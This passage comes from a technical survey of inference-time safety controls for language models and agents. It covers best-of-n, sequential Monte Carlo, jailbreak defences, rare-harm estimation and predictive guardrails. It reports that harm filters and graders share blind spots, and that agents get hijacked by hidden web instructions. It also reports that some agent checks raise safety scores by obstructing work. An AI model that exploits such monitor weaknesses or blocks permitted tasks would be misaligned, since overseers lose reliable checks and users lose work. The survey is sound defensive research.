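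The balance between blocking attacks and avoiding false refusals depends heavily on the refusal threshold. With Vicuna, raising it from 0.75 to 0.80 increased false refusals from 3% to 25% on one set of questions. Lowering it to 0.70 raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 16%. The original threshold still gave 5% successful attacks and 4% false refusals on a jailbreak set and a set of harmless questions not used in the main tests.

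SEAT was less effective on models that readily answer harmful requests without a jailbreak. On a standard set of such requests, it cut the rate of harmful answers from 93% to 23% with Dolphin and from 81% to 18% with Falcon. The added delay was fairly small, at 25% on a mixture of mostly ordinary requests.

### SMC at matched computation

*Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth, 2026) comes closest to an equal-compute comparison of best-of-n and SMC on harmful text. The researchers steered a small diffusion language model towards toxic text, starting from 15 neutral openings such as "The book". Each method generated ten continuations of each opening, with the same number of diffusion-model evaluations.

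They also tested nested SMC, which looks ahead by proposing several next states for each particle, scoring them, and picking one with probability proportional to its weight. The average weight of the proposals then becomes the particle's weight. This approximates the twist-guided proposals described earlier. A "fully adapted" version looks ahead before resampling, so that copies of the same particle can continue differently.

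A classifier rated 0.3% of the unmodified model's texts as toxic. The share rose to 2.2% with best-of-n, 25% with ordinary SMC using four particles, and 39 to 40% with the two nested versions. Best-of-n yielded few toxic texts because this model produces them so rarely that a small batch seldom contains any. SMC could continue partial texts that were becoming toxic.

Harmless text is usually more common than this, so the result matters mainly for prompts like those where best-of-32 failed. SMC might find more acceptable answers to such prompts, but this experiment did not test that.

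The comparison also leaves out the compute used for scoring. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues assume classifier calls take little compute, but SMC scores every particle at each of 50 steps, and nested SMC scores several candidates per particle. Their classifier is a RoBERTa model, and even the smaller standard RoBERTa has as many layers as this diffusion model. In the Saffron-1 test, which included scoring compute, best-of-n beat the two standard searches.

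### When the guiding scorer also grades the result

If the same scorer selects the answers and grades them, the results don't show its mistakes. The filter from the earlier example misses 10% of harmful outputs and flags 5% of harmless ones. If half of a model's outputs are harmful, the filter flags 47.5% of the unfiltered outputs and none of those it accepts. A test graded by this filter would therefore show the rate of harmful outputs falling from 47.5% to zero, when it actually fell from 50% to 9.5%.

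A second scorer with the same error rates but independent mistakes would flag about 13% of the accepted outputs. Since it catches 90% of harmful text and wrongly flags 5% of harmless text, the share of accepted outputs that are harmful is (0.131 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 9.5%. But if the second scorer misses the same harmful outputs as the first, it will find none of those that were accepted. Two scorers trained on similar data may share many mistakes, so a different name or a larger network is not enough to make the second one independent.

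In the InferenceGuard tests, Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to train the critic, guide the search and decide whether an answer was safe, and they did the same with the helpfulness model. Their results therefore measure how well the answers score on those two models, not how often a person would find the answers harmful. The Saffron-1 results have a similar weakness, because the guiding network was trained using Llama Guard, which probably also graded the answers.

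SEAT's main results also rely on Llama Guard, but Tan and colleagues added two other graders. Qwen3-30B, a general language model, rated the harmfulness of SEAT's answers between 1.0 and 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, gave Vicuna's answers toxicity scores of 0.36 to 0.48 without a defence and 0.05 to 0.15 with SEAT. So the reduction is not specific to Llama Guard. However, any grader can easily recognise a standard refusal as safe, so these scores are weaker evidence about the answers SEAT did not refuse.

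Yadala Chanchu and colleagues show the problem most clearly because they report results from both the guiding classifier and a separate one. The table shows the percentage of texts each classifier rated toxic when the method used eight particles and the more thorough of its two scoring settings.

| Method | Guiding classifier | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SMC | 67% | 59% |
| Nested SMC, 4 candidates per particle | 71% | 64% |
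| Nested SMC, 8 candidates per particle | 74% | 59% |

Looking ahead with eight candidates gained 7 percentage points over ordinary SMC when the guiding classifier did the grading, but nothing when the separate classifier did. In another series with the fully adapted version, going from 16 to 32 candidates lowered the figure from 74% to 71% on the guiding classifier and from 66% to 51% on the separate one. The samples are small, so some of this is noise, but it fits the pattern of over-optimisation. Grading methods with the same scorer that guides them also tends to favour whichever method searches hardest, so it can distort the ranking of methods as well as the size of the gain.

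### What an equal-compute test would need

No published study appears to have compared best-of-n, rejection sampling and sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) on the same safety benchmark with equal computation. Golowich and colleagues compared best-of-n with SMC but did not measure harm.

Such a test would need the same base model, prompts, final harm filter and refusal rule for all three methods. The SEAT results show how much the refusal rule matters. If best-of-n and rejection sampling both use a yes-or-no filter, are limited to N complete samples and refuse when none pass, they should have identical rates of harm and refusal, because each returns a random passing answer. Rejection sampling usually needs fewer samples, so with the same average computation it could use a higher limit on difficult prompts.

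The test would have to count every call to a scorer, as well as the text the model writes. It should also report waiting time. SMC would need a twist function trained to avoid harm, and the test should spread the compute used for that training over a realistic number of answers.

A test comparing these methods should include ordinary requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and harmful requests with and without jailbreaks. It should run each method at several refusal thresholds, since at a single threshold one method can look safer just by refusing more. Graders that weren't used to select the answers, including people, should judge the complete answers. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 2% and 4% requires about 1,100 prompts per method, and lower rates require far more.

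## How can very rare harm be measured?

A control that lets through one harmful answer in a million can still allow harm every day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million rate would produce about 2,500 harmful answers a day. Yet a test of 10,000 answers would have a 99% chance of finding no harmful ones.

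### Why plain sampling needs so many runs

The simplest estimate of a harm rate p is the share of harmful answers in N independent runs. Its relative standard error is

√((1 − p) / (N · p)),

or about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of harmful answers. An error of 10% therefore takes about 100 harmful answers, and at a rate of one in a million, finding them takes about 100 million runs. Showing only that the rate is below one in a million takes fewer. If the rate were that high, three million runs would all be harmless just 5% of the time, so three million clean runs are good evidence that it is lower.

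These figures assume a perfect harm scorer. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful and the scorer wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. A million answers then produce about 100 false alarms, and the measured rate is about 100 times too high. People can correct this by reading the flagged answers, but they won't find harm the scorer missed. As in the earlier comparisons, a control that is a filter needs a different scorer to grade it.

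### Splitting a rare event into likelier stages

Multilevel splitting and its close relative, subset simulation, replace one very rare event with a series of more common ones. Suppose a graded score measures how close a sample comes to being harmful, and each level is a higher threshold on that score. Then

P(harm) = P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · … · P(harm | last level).

The adaptive version works as follows:

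1. Generate N samples and score them.
2. Set the next level so that a tenth of the samples reach it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are N samples again. Change the copies at random, but undo any change that takes a sample below the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the samples are harmful.

If the samples have passed five levels and 12% of the last population is harmful, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.12, or 1.2 in a million.

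Each stage estimates a probability of 0.1 from N samples, so its relative variance is 0.9/(0.1 · N) = 9/N. The relative variances of six independent stages add up to 54/N. A relative error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, so N is 5,400. The six stages then use 32,400 samples in total, about 3,000 times fewer than plain sampling. The reduction comes from the copying in step 3. Without it, the program would have to find thousands of samples for the last stage from scratch, which takes as many runs as plain sampling.

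This calculation assumes that the changed copies are nearly independent. If each later stage effectively had only 540 independent samples, one for each survivor, the error would be 29% instead of 10%. For an event with a rate of one in 100,000, *SCARCE* (2026) gives a more cautious figure for subset simulation of about 100,000 samples, compared with 22,500 from the ideal formula.

Independence is hard to achieve with text, because small edits seldom turn one way of causing harm into a very different one. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) explores a model's possible answers through such local changes, guided by a score. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on events with known rates, and the method found none rarer than about one in 100,000.

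The calculation also assumes that useful intermediate levels are known. An agent either deletes a database or doesn't, and it isn't obvious how to rank the runs in which it doesn't. Yang and colleagues point out that the perfect score for an unfinished trajectory is its probability of ending in the event, which is the ideal twist value. Before the model has written anything, that probability is the rate being measured. Training a network to predict the probability requires examples of the event, and ordinary sampling produces only one per million runs.

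### Moving effort towards promising text

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) can avoid editing finished texts, because copies of an unfinished text diverge as the model continues them. SMC also gives an unbiased estimate of Z, which is the harm rate if φ is 1 for harmful trajectories and 0 for all others. Weighted Ensemble sampling, a variant that Liu and colleagues adapted from molecular simulation, needs no trained twist function. At each checkpoint, it sorts the unfinished texts into groups with similar prospects, gives each group about the same number of particles, and divides each group's total weight equally among its particles.

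Suppose 1,000 particles start with a weight of 0.001 each, and at the first checkpoint 990 look ordinary and ten look risky. Each group then gets 500 particles. The risky group has a total weight of 0.01, so each of its particles has a weight of 0.00002, while each ordinary particle has 0.00198. The base model writes all the text, and the final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers. If five risky particles produce harmful answers, they add 0.0001 to the estimate.

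The estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, but poor groups make it vary widely from run to run. A single ordinary-looking particle that ends harmfully adds 0.00198 to the estimate, as much as 99 promising ones that end harmfully. Liu and colleagues found that a harm scorer gives little information on the first few tokens of an answer, so they group early texts by the model's internal activations and switch to the scorer later.

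The main test used the small story model and toxicity classifier from the earlier experiments with twisted SMC. For one prompt, plain sampling gave an estimated rate of 12.4 highly toxic stories per million. Each method then produced 40 separate estimates, each from 14,336 samples. The last row is calculated from the formula for plain sampling.

| Method | Mean estimate, per million | Standard deviation | Estimates of zero |
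|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then scorer | 12.9 | 20.0 | 3% |
| Weighted Ensemble, scorer only | 18.6 | 47.9 | 6% |
| Twisted SMC | 13.7 | 43.1 | 12.5% |
| Plain sampling | 12.4 | 29.4 | 84% |

The best version is less accurate than the 4% gap between its mean and the reference suggests. The reference comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, so its standard error is 28%. The mean of 40 estimates with a standard deviation of 20.0 has a standard error of about 25%. A single estimate is typically off by more than the rate itself. Weighted Ensemble seldom returns zero, which makes it much better than plain sampling at finding examples, but it estimated the rate only about as accurately as plain sampling with twice as many samples.

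Liu and colleagues also tested jailbreak prompts on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 1,024 samples per estimate. The harm rates in three categories were 0.25%, 2.6% and 3.8%. Weighted Ensemble's estimates varied less than plain sampling's would in the first category, but not in the other two. These rates are thousands of times higher than one in a million, so the test provides little evidence about the rarest harms.

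A more distinctive advantage of Weighted Ensemble is that its samples remain useful when the definition of harm changes. In another story test, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from 44 to 289 per million. Weighted Ensemble runs grouped by activations still gave estimates within about 2% of the reference. Reused samples from twisted SMC gave an estimate 61% too low, because the twist had steered the model away from stories that were toxic only under the new definition.

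### Making the event more common

Importance sampling estimates the rate of a rare event by sampling from a model that produces it more often, then weighting the samples to correct for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, created unsafe versions of a model by adjusting its internal activations. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

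Adaptive multilevel twisted SMC, by Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, trains a twist function in stages, on samples with progressively higher classifier scores, according to *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). Training can therefore start before any sample shows the rare behaviour, which was not possible for the earlier toxicity twist with a strict threshold. But the method needs a classifier whose intermediate scores are informative.

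Yang and colleagues go further by changing the model's weights. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, makes the event more likely, while a penalty limits how far the altered model moves from the original. They tested it on more than 300 events with independently estimated rates as low as one in a billion, using models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. When the event was the presence of particular tokens, at rates between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the compute for training. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, on average. That is far from 10% accuracy, but it is enough to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

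### Rare prompts instead of rare answers

All these methods fix a prompt and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to harm. Others always take the model's most probable token and estimate how often a random prompt leads to harm. The two rates can differ greatly. If a model answers one prompt in a million harmfully every time, the first rate is 100% for that prompt, but the second is one in a million. If it instead answers every prompt harmfully once in a million runs, the second rate could be zero, because the most probable tokens may never form a harmful answer.

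*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies how often random text makes a chosen token the model's most probable next one. It builds on *Low probability estimation in language models*, which compared importance sampling with estimates based on activations. Its version of adaptive multilevel splitting changes activations instead of prompts. Activations are lists of numbers, so the program can move them gradually towards the event. But the method needs a statistical model of which activations are typical, and any error in that model biases the estimate.

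They tested their method on transformers with one, two and four layers, at rates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. When the error measure penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the method beat the strongest alternative on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. The alternative tends to overestimate, so it could do better when the measure penalised underestimates heavily. A safety test might reasonably use such a measure, since underestimating a harm rate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

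*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that only needs to send prompts and read the answers. It draws a short list of random numbers and turns it into a prompt by using the numbers to choose tokens from a second, open model. Subset simulation then makes small changes to the numbers and keeps the changes that lead to answers above the current level.

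Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated the probability of overlong answers and, on the open models, repetitive ones, using as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. So few samples limit precision, since even two ideal stages of 100 samples each would estimate a 1% rate with a relative error of 42%. The results also depend on which open model supplies the tokens. Eshra and colleagues therefore use these probabilities to compare models, not to estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

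| Method | What varies | Access needed | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble | Answers | Ability to continue a text; activations for best results | Plain sampling as reference, with rates down to about one in 100,000 |
| Adaptive multilevel twisted SMC | Answers | Next-token probabilities and a graded score | Error of the estimated rate |
| Unsafe model versions | Answers | Activations | Plain sampling as reference, with rates around one in 10,000 |
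| Iterative Unalignment | Answers | Model weights | Independent references, down to one in a billion |
| Splitting on activations | Prompts | Activations | Small transformers, down to one in a billion |
| RARETRAP | Artificial prompts | Queries only | Overlong and repetitive answers from 12 models |

### Do the samplers find typical examples?

A model altered to produce harm may produce only some of the forms that harm usually takes. Importance weights correct for forms that are too common or too rare in the samples, but not for forms that never appear. The estimate is then too low, and the error cannot be detected from the samples alone.

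To build PosteriorBench, Xun and colleagues drew 50 million answers of up to 50 tokens to each of 20 prompts from a model with 0.8 billion parameters. They used simple text rules to label the billion answers for seven behaviours, such as profanity or mentioning goblins. Across the 21 test tasks, the behaviour's original rate ranges from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and each task has hundreds of genuine examples for comparison. An altered model has to show the behaviour in at least 10% of its answers, using no more than twice the original compute per answer. The benchmark then measures the KL divergence in both directions to check whether the altered model covers the genuine examples and whether its own examples are realistic.

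No method was accurate with little computation. Changing the system prompt or adjusting activations required little computation, but stopped improving results after about 100,000 model calls. Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples overtook them after about a million calls and kept improving. However, if one answer in 100,000 is harmful, finding each example takes about 100,000 answers. Almost all the more elaborate training methods, including contrastive twist learning, did worse than this simple fine-tuning for the same amount of computation.

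On one profanity task, fine-tuning used 3.7 million calls and reached a divergence of 3.1, meaning a typical genuine example was about 22 times less probable under the altered model than it should have been. The best system prompt used 19,000 calls, but its divergence was 25.1, which is a factor of about 80 billion. Models with lower divergence also gave more accurate estimates of the rate.

These tasks used short answers and behaviours that are easy to recognise. Every method had a higher divergence on two more complex behaviours in longer answers, partly because divergence adds up over the length of a text. The benchmark gives each method only a yes-or-no label, so it leaves out adaptive multilevel twisted SMC, which might do better where a good graded score exists. Xun and colleagues argue that most harmful behaviours have no such score.

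### Training on the failures found

The same samplers can supply failures for training, as in RePULSe, the method described earlier that trains a second model to produce low-reward answers. If the main model fails once in a million answers and each training update uses 1,000 answers, ordinary reinforcement learning sees about one failure per 1,000 updates. A second model that fails in 10% of its answers would supply 100 failures per update. The second model's target distribution is proportional to

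p(x) · e^(−βr(x)),

where p is the main model and r is the reward, so low-reward answers get more weight. Zhao and colleagues train the second model to cover as many kinds of these answers as possible, because the main model learns directly only from failures that the second one produces. They report that RePULSe also made models more resistant to adversarial prompts than standard reinforcement learning did.

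The variety of the failures seems to matter as well as their number. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty generate many answers to a harmful prompt in stages and keep a small, diverse set. Safety training on the unsafe answers in this set reduced the attack success rate by 33% more than training on unsafe answers from independent sampling.

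Measuring the harm rate after such training requires a new search. The old sampler still concentrates on the failures that training made less likely, so its estimate may show a large improvement while missing other kinds of failure. Weighted Ensemble can run directly on the retrained model because it doesn't rely on a twist function or altered model that could be out of date.

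## Do the methods carry over to agents that act?

Best-of-n, rejection sampling and sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) all discard some of the text they generate. For a chat model this is harmless, because nobody reads the discarded answers. But an agent that runs commands, sends emails or buys things changes the world during a run, and discarding the run doesn't undo the agent's actions. The methods carry over fully only where a program can copy and reset the agent's environment.

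An agent alternates between actions and observations. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) writes its trajectory as a₁, ω₁, a₂, ω₂ and so on, where aₜ is an action, such as a shell command, and ωₜ is what the agent observes afterwards. The model chooses the actions, but the environment determines the observations, so the probability of a trajectory is

p0(x) = p0(a₁) · P(ω₁ | a₁) · p0(a₂ | a₁, ω₁) · P(ω₂ | a₁, ω₁, a₂) · …,

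where P describes the environment. Nobody knows P for a real server or website. Selection doesn't need it if every sample comes from the real environment or an exact copy, because P then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the importance weight and cancels. If the samples come from a simulator that behaves differently, P does not cancel, and the weights are wrong by an unknown factor.

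### Freeing space on a full server

In the earlier example, an agent with a full server deleted the backups in 20% of runs. Suppose it deletes old logs in another 50% and clears a download cache in the remaining 30%. How well each method can protect the backups depends on whether the program can copy the server, can only compare written plans, or has to act on the live server step by step.

| Method | Copied server | Written plans | Live server |
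|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | Runs four copies to the end, then keeps one | Compares four complete plans before anything runs | Compares four proposed commands before running one |
| Rejection sampling | Runs one copy to the end, and resets it if the run fails the check | Draws complete plans until one passes | Draws commands until one passes, then runs it |
| SMC, 4 particles | Compares four copies after each command, and replaces bad ones with copies of good ones | Compares four unfinished plans as the model writes them | Picks one of four proposed commands in proportion to weight |

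On a copied server, the harm scorer can check whether the backups are still on the disk. If each run has a 20% chance of deleting them, all four runs in best-of-4 will do so with a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, and the program then has to refuse. Rejection sampling needs 1.25 runs on average to get one that keeps the backups. SMC can drop a run when the agent opens the backup folder, before it deletes anything. This saves little computation in a task of three commands, but it could save a lot in a task of several hundred.

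A written plan does no damage until someone carries it out, but the scorer has to predict what the commands would do. It can't tell from the name "/data/old", for example, that the folder contains the backups. Suppose 20% of plans delete the backups and the scorer detects only half of these. Then 11% of the plans that pass delete the backups (0.10/0.90). Rejection sampling returns a backup-deleting plan about 11% of the time, and so does best-of-4 if it picks at random among the plans that pass. If best-of-4 instead picks the passing plan that frees the most space, and the backups are the largest files on the disk, it returns a backup-deleting plan whenever at least one of the four is undetected, which happens 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴).

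On the live server, running four complete plans and then choosing among them would delete the backups 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), whichever run the program chose. The program can only choose the next command, before that command runs. With only one server, SMC has only one particle, so it loses its main advantage, which is replacing a trajectory that has gone wrong with a copy of a better one.

### Copying and resetting the environment

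A coding agent's environment includes the files on disk and the memory of running programs. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that a sandbox has to restore both to the same moment, because if it restores only the files, a running program may still rely on file contents that no longer exist. The paper's sandbox saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. In a test on software repair, the average step changed 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the files.

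The DeltaBox sandbox took 11 milliseconds to save a checkpoint, which added no delay because the agent was already waiting for the language model. Restoring a checkpoint took 1.9 milliseconds on average. Two existing sandboxes needed about a second to save and half a second to restore, and copying the files and repeating every earlier command took 14 seconds. Managing the environment took 39 to 51% of the total time in a tree search with those older methods, compared with 1 to 2% with DeltaBox.

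Programs that hold more data in memory are slower to copy. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cloned a running chip-design session in 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds for the usual method of saving and reloading it. The copies share memory until one of them changes it, which reduced memory use by 31 to 72%. *SPROUT* (2026) simplifies copying by forbidding background processes, so everything that persists between steps is on disk. It restores the files together with the agent's context from the same step.

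None of these tools can undo effects outside the sandbox. After a rollback, DeltaBox can resend a request to a language model or repeat a download, but it can't reverse a write to a remote database. For such cases, Dong and colleagues suggest using transactions on the remote service, holding back outputs, or taking actions that compensate for earlier ones. Even inside its virtual machine, DeltaBox restores only the files in the folder it manages for the task. If the backups were outside that folder, a discarded run could delete them permanently.

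Chance events can also make a risky plan look safe, even when the agent is tested on a perfect copy of the server. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between a careful plan that is harmless 90% of the time and a risky one that is harmless 50% of the time. Whether a run causes harm depends on what other programs are doing. If the selection program keeps a random harmless run, 36% of the runs it keeps will have used the risky plan. This doesn't matter if the finished copy replaces the real server. But if the selection program repeats the chosen commands on the real server, other programs may behave differently, and the chance of harm is 24%, only slightly better than the 30% without selection. Running each plan in several copies and comparing the averages would favour the careful plan and bring the chance of harm closer to 10%.

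Copies are also useful for testing an agent before deployment. In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) searched the tree of likely actions and observations instead of running the agent a few times, and found unsafe trajectories that ordinary sampling had missed.

### Agentic Monte Carlo

The most direct test of SMC on agents is Agentic Monte Carlo, the method of Hwang and colleagues for models available only through a commercial service. It runs N copies of the agent in parallel, each in its own simulated environment. After step t, it updates a trajectory's weight by

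wₜ = wₜ₋₁ · exp(V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) + r(sₜ₋₁)/β).

Here sₜ is the state after t steps, r is the reward earned in a state, and V(sₜ) is the logarithm of the average of e^(R/β), where R is the total reward from that state to the end of the run. The formula is the usual ratio of successive twist values, written with logarithms. The last term adds back the reward that V no longer includes because the agent has already earned it. With β = 1, suppose a state has a value of 0.6, of which 0.2 is a reward earned there, and the next state has a value of 0.4. The exponent is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0, so the weight stays the same. If the next state had a value of 0.7, the weight would be multiplied by e^0.3, or about 1.35.

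To estimate V, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on the agent's own runs. The models take the instruction, the history and the current state as input and predict the remaining reward. For each training task, they drew three runs, or eight for the benchmark with the fewest tasks, and kept only the best one. That makes the estimates optimistic. If the agent succeeds at a task in half of all runs, the best of three succeeds 87.5% of the time. This would be a serious flaw in a harm control, because the training data would contain few promising runs that go wrong.

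They tested the method on three simulated environments with N = 15. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that matches a description and is scored on how well its purchase matches. In SciWorld, it carries out elementary science experiments and earns points for each completed stage. In TextCraft, it crafts items from ingredients, as in Minecraft, and receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The table compares a single run, best-of-15, SMC with values from an untrained model prompted for a score, and SMC with the trained values.

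| Environment and agent | Single run | Best-of-15 | SMC, prompted values | SMC, trained values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.625 |
| WebShop, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.418 | 0.488 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.522 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.640 | 0.673 |
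| SciWorld, GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.506 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.765 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.815 | 0.790 |

With trained values, SMC beat best-of-15 in eight of the nine comparisons, although in most of them, going from one run to best-of-15 improved results far more than going from best-of-15 to SMC. With prompted values, SMC beat best-of-15 in four comparisons, tied in one and lost in four, so its consistent advantage depended on training the values.

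The exception was GPT-5.1 on TextCraft. Hwang and colleagues suspect that this agent's runs were too short and too similar for the network to learn much from them, so the program sometimes dropped runs that would have succeeded. Such a result is also possible under their theory. They prove, in a simplified setting with perfect values, that resampling raises the average quality of the runs, but it can lower the quality of the best one. Suppose one of two runs is certain to succeed and the other certain to fail. Best-of-2 always succeeds, but SMC with β = 1 weights the two runs in the ratio e to 1, so it draws two copies of the failing run 7% of the time.

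Resampling at a few well-chosen steps worked better than resampling often. The program resampled once in WebShop, at step 6 of at most 10, once in TextCraft, at step 4 of at most 20, and twice in SciWorld. In a WebShop test with five trajectories, this fixed schedule scored 0.454, while resampling whenever the effective sample size fell below a threshold scored between 0.387 and 0.435. Resampling rarely also means making few copies of the environment. However, the best steps differ from task to task, and the researchers had to find them by trial.

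Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) can make a cheap agent competitive with an expensive one. On SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini with SMC scored 0.673 for about $0.06 per task, while GPT-5.1 with best-of-15 scored 0.533 for $0.18. On the other two benchmarks, the cheaper agent cost less than half as much but scored slightly lower. On a 3-billion-parameter agent, reinforcement learning with GRPO cost $395 to train and $5 to run on the test tasks, and scored 0.182. SMC with 20 trajectories cost $148 to train and $211 to run, and scored 0.216. Running the test tasks a second time would make GRPO cheaper overall.

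For both SMC and best-of-15, the reported run is the one with the highest benchmark reward. The scores therefore measure the best of 15 runs, selected without scoring errors. A real shopping agent would not have this reward before it paid. When the reward is unavailable, Hwang and colleagues suggest choosing the run with the largest weight, which depends on the learned values. Using the method as a safety control would also require replacing the reward with a harm scorer and training the value network on enough harmful runs to recognise how they begin.

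### Fleet of Agents

*Fleet of Agents* (2024), by Potamitis, Klein and colleagues, describes an earlier particle method for agents that gets its values only by prompting a language model. The method runs several agents independently for a few steps, prompts the model to rate each agent's state, and resamples the agents in proportion to a function of the ratings. Like the particle filtering of Puri and colleagues, it does not sample from σ.

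The method can also backtrack by resampling from states that the agents visited earlier, which lets the population recover if every agent has made the same mistake. It multiplies a state's value by γ for each step since the visit, so with γ = 0.5, a state rated 0.8 two steps ago counts as 0.2. On a number puzzle, success fell both without backtracking (γ = 0) and with no discount for age (γ = 1). An agent that acts can backtrack only to states that have been saved, and restoring a saved state doesn't reverse effects outside it.

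On 50 WebShop tasks with GPT-3.5, Fleet of Agents scored 75.6 out of 100 and cost $1.68 in total. A tree search called LATS scored 66.1 and cost $232, and human experts scored 82.1. Hwang and colleagues tried the Fleet of Agents rating prompt in their own sampler, with Llama as the agent. With this prompt, the sampler scored 0.580 on WebShop, compared with 0.625 with trained values and 0.562 for best-of-15. Like the Agentic Monte Carlo tests, these tests measured task success, not safety.

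### Predicting consequences before acting

When a program cannot try an action in a copy of the environment, it can use a *world model*, which predicts how an action will change the environment. The planner in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) simulates each candidate action for several steps, discards those predicted to break a safety rule, and picks the most useful of the rest. If none remain, it defers. Each simulation assumes that the agent does nothing after the first action, so the planner can predict delayed effects of that action but not harm that the agent's later actions would complete.

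*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the world model for agents that operate a computer. The model predicts a proposed action's immediate effect and its effect on the rest of the task, then lists the safety rules the action would break. If the risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. The design allows several candidates per step, but the experiments used one at a time, so the method as tested is closer to rejection sampling than to best-of-n. However, the explanation changes the prompt, so later proposals no longer come from the original distribution, as they would in rejection sampling.

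GPT-4o, acting as the agent, followed the safety rules on 99% of OS-Harm tasks, up from 87%, and its success rate rose from 22 to 35%. On WASP, where web pages contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent, compliance rose from 54.8 to 97.6% and success from 63.1 to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, which judges each action without predicting its consequences, reached 93% compliance on both benchmarks.

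These results depended heavily on the world model and on the explanations. With four of the six predictors that Chen and colleagues tried, compliance on OS-Harm was only 92 to 94%, and success stayed between 19 and 24%. On tasks with delayed risks, removing the explanation of the risk left compliance at 100%, but the agent completed only 15.9% of the tasks, compared with 22.7% with no guardrail. Blocking bad actions was enough for safety, but the agent needed the explanations to find better actions.

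A later test with newer models found smaller and less consistent gains. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with no predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction, and agents whose actions had to pass a check based on a prediction. The table compares the first group with the third. The safety and completion scores range from 0 to 100 and come from office-style computer tasks. The last column gives the percentage of simulated household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

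| Agent | Safety: no check / check | Completion: no check / check | Safe household tasks: no check / check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 26.0 |

The mandatory check made all four agents safer on the computer tasks, but only one of them safer on the household tasks. It used 6.3 times as many tokens on the computer tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks. Optional predictions were less useful. On the computer tasks, the agents requested them in only 25 to 47% of runs, and two of the four became less safe. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) also reports that many agents tend not to use such a tool, and that this tendency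 is stronger in more capable models.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of the predictions mattered. With Qwen as the agent, replacing the predictions with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points and lowered the completion score by 10.5. Inverting the predictions gave a safety score of 90.1, the highest they report for this agent, and a completion score of 13.7. Some of the apparent benefit of a check may therefore come from obstructing the agent, since an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules.

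They then ran each proposed action in a separate sandbox first, to get its actual result instead of a predicted one. The safety score was 84.7, no better than the 85.1 with predictions, because the agent still broke rules later in the run. Checking one action at a time cannot detect harm that takes several steps. A good twist function would have to anticipate such harm, and the predictors were poor at this. Several missed many more risks when they had to look beyond the next action. Even then, their overall accuracy sometimes hardly changed, because most actions are safe and easy to label correctly.

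### Choosing among several actions

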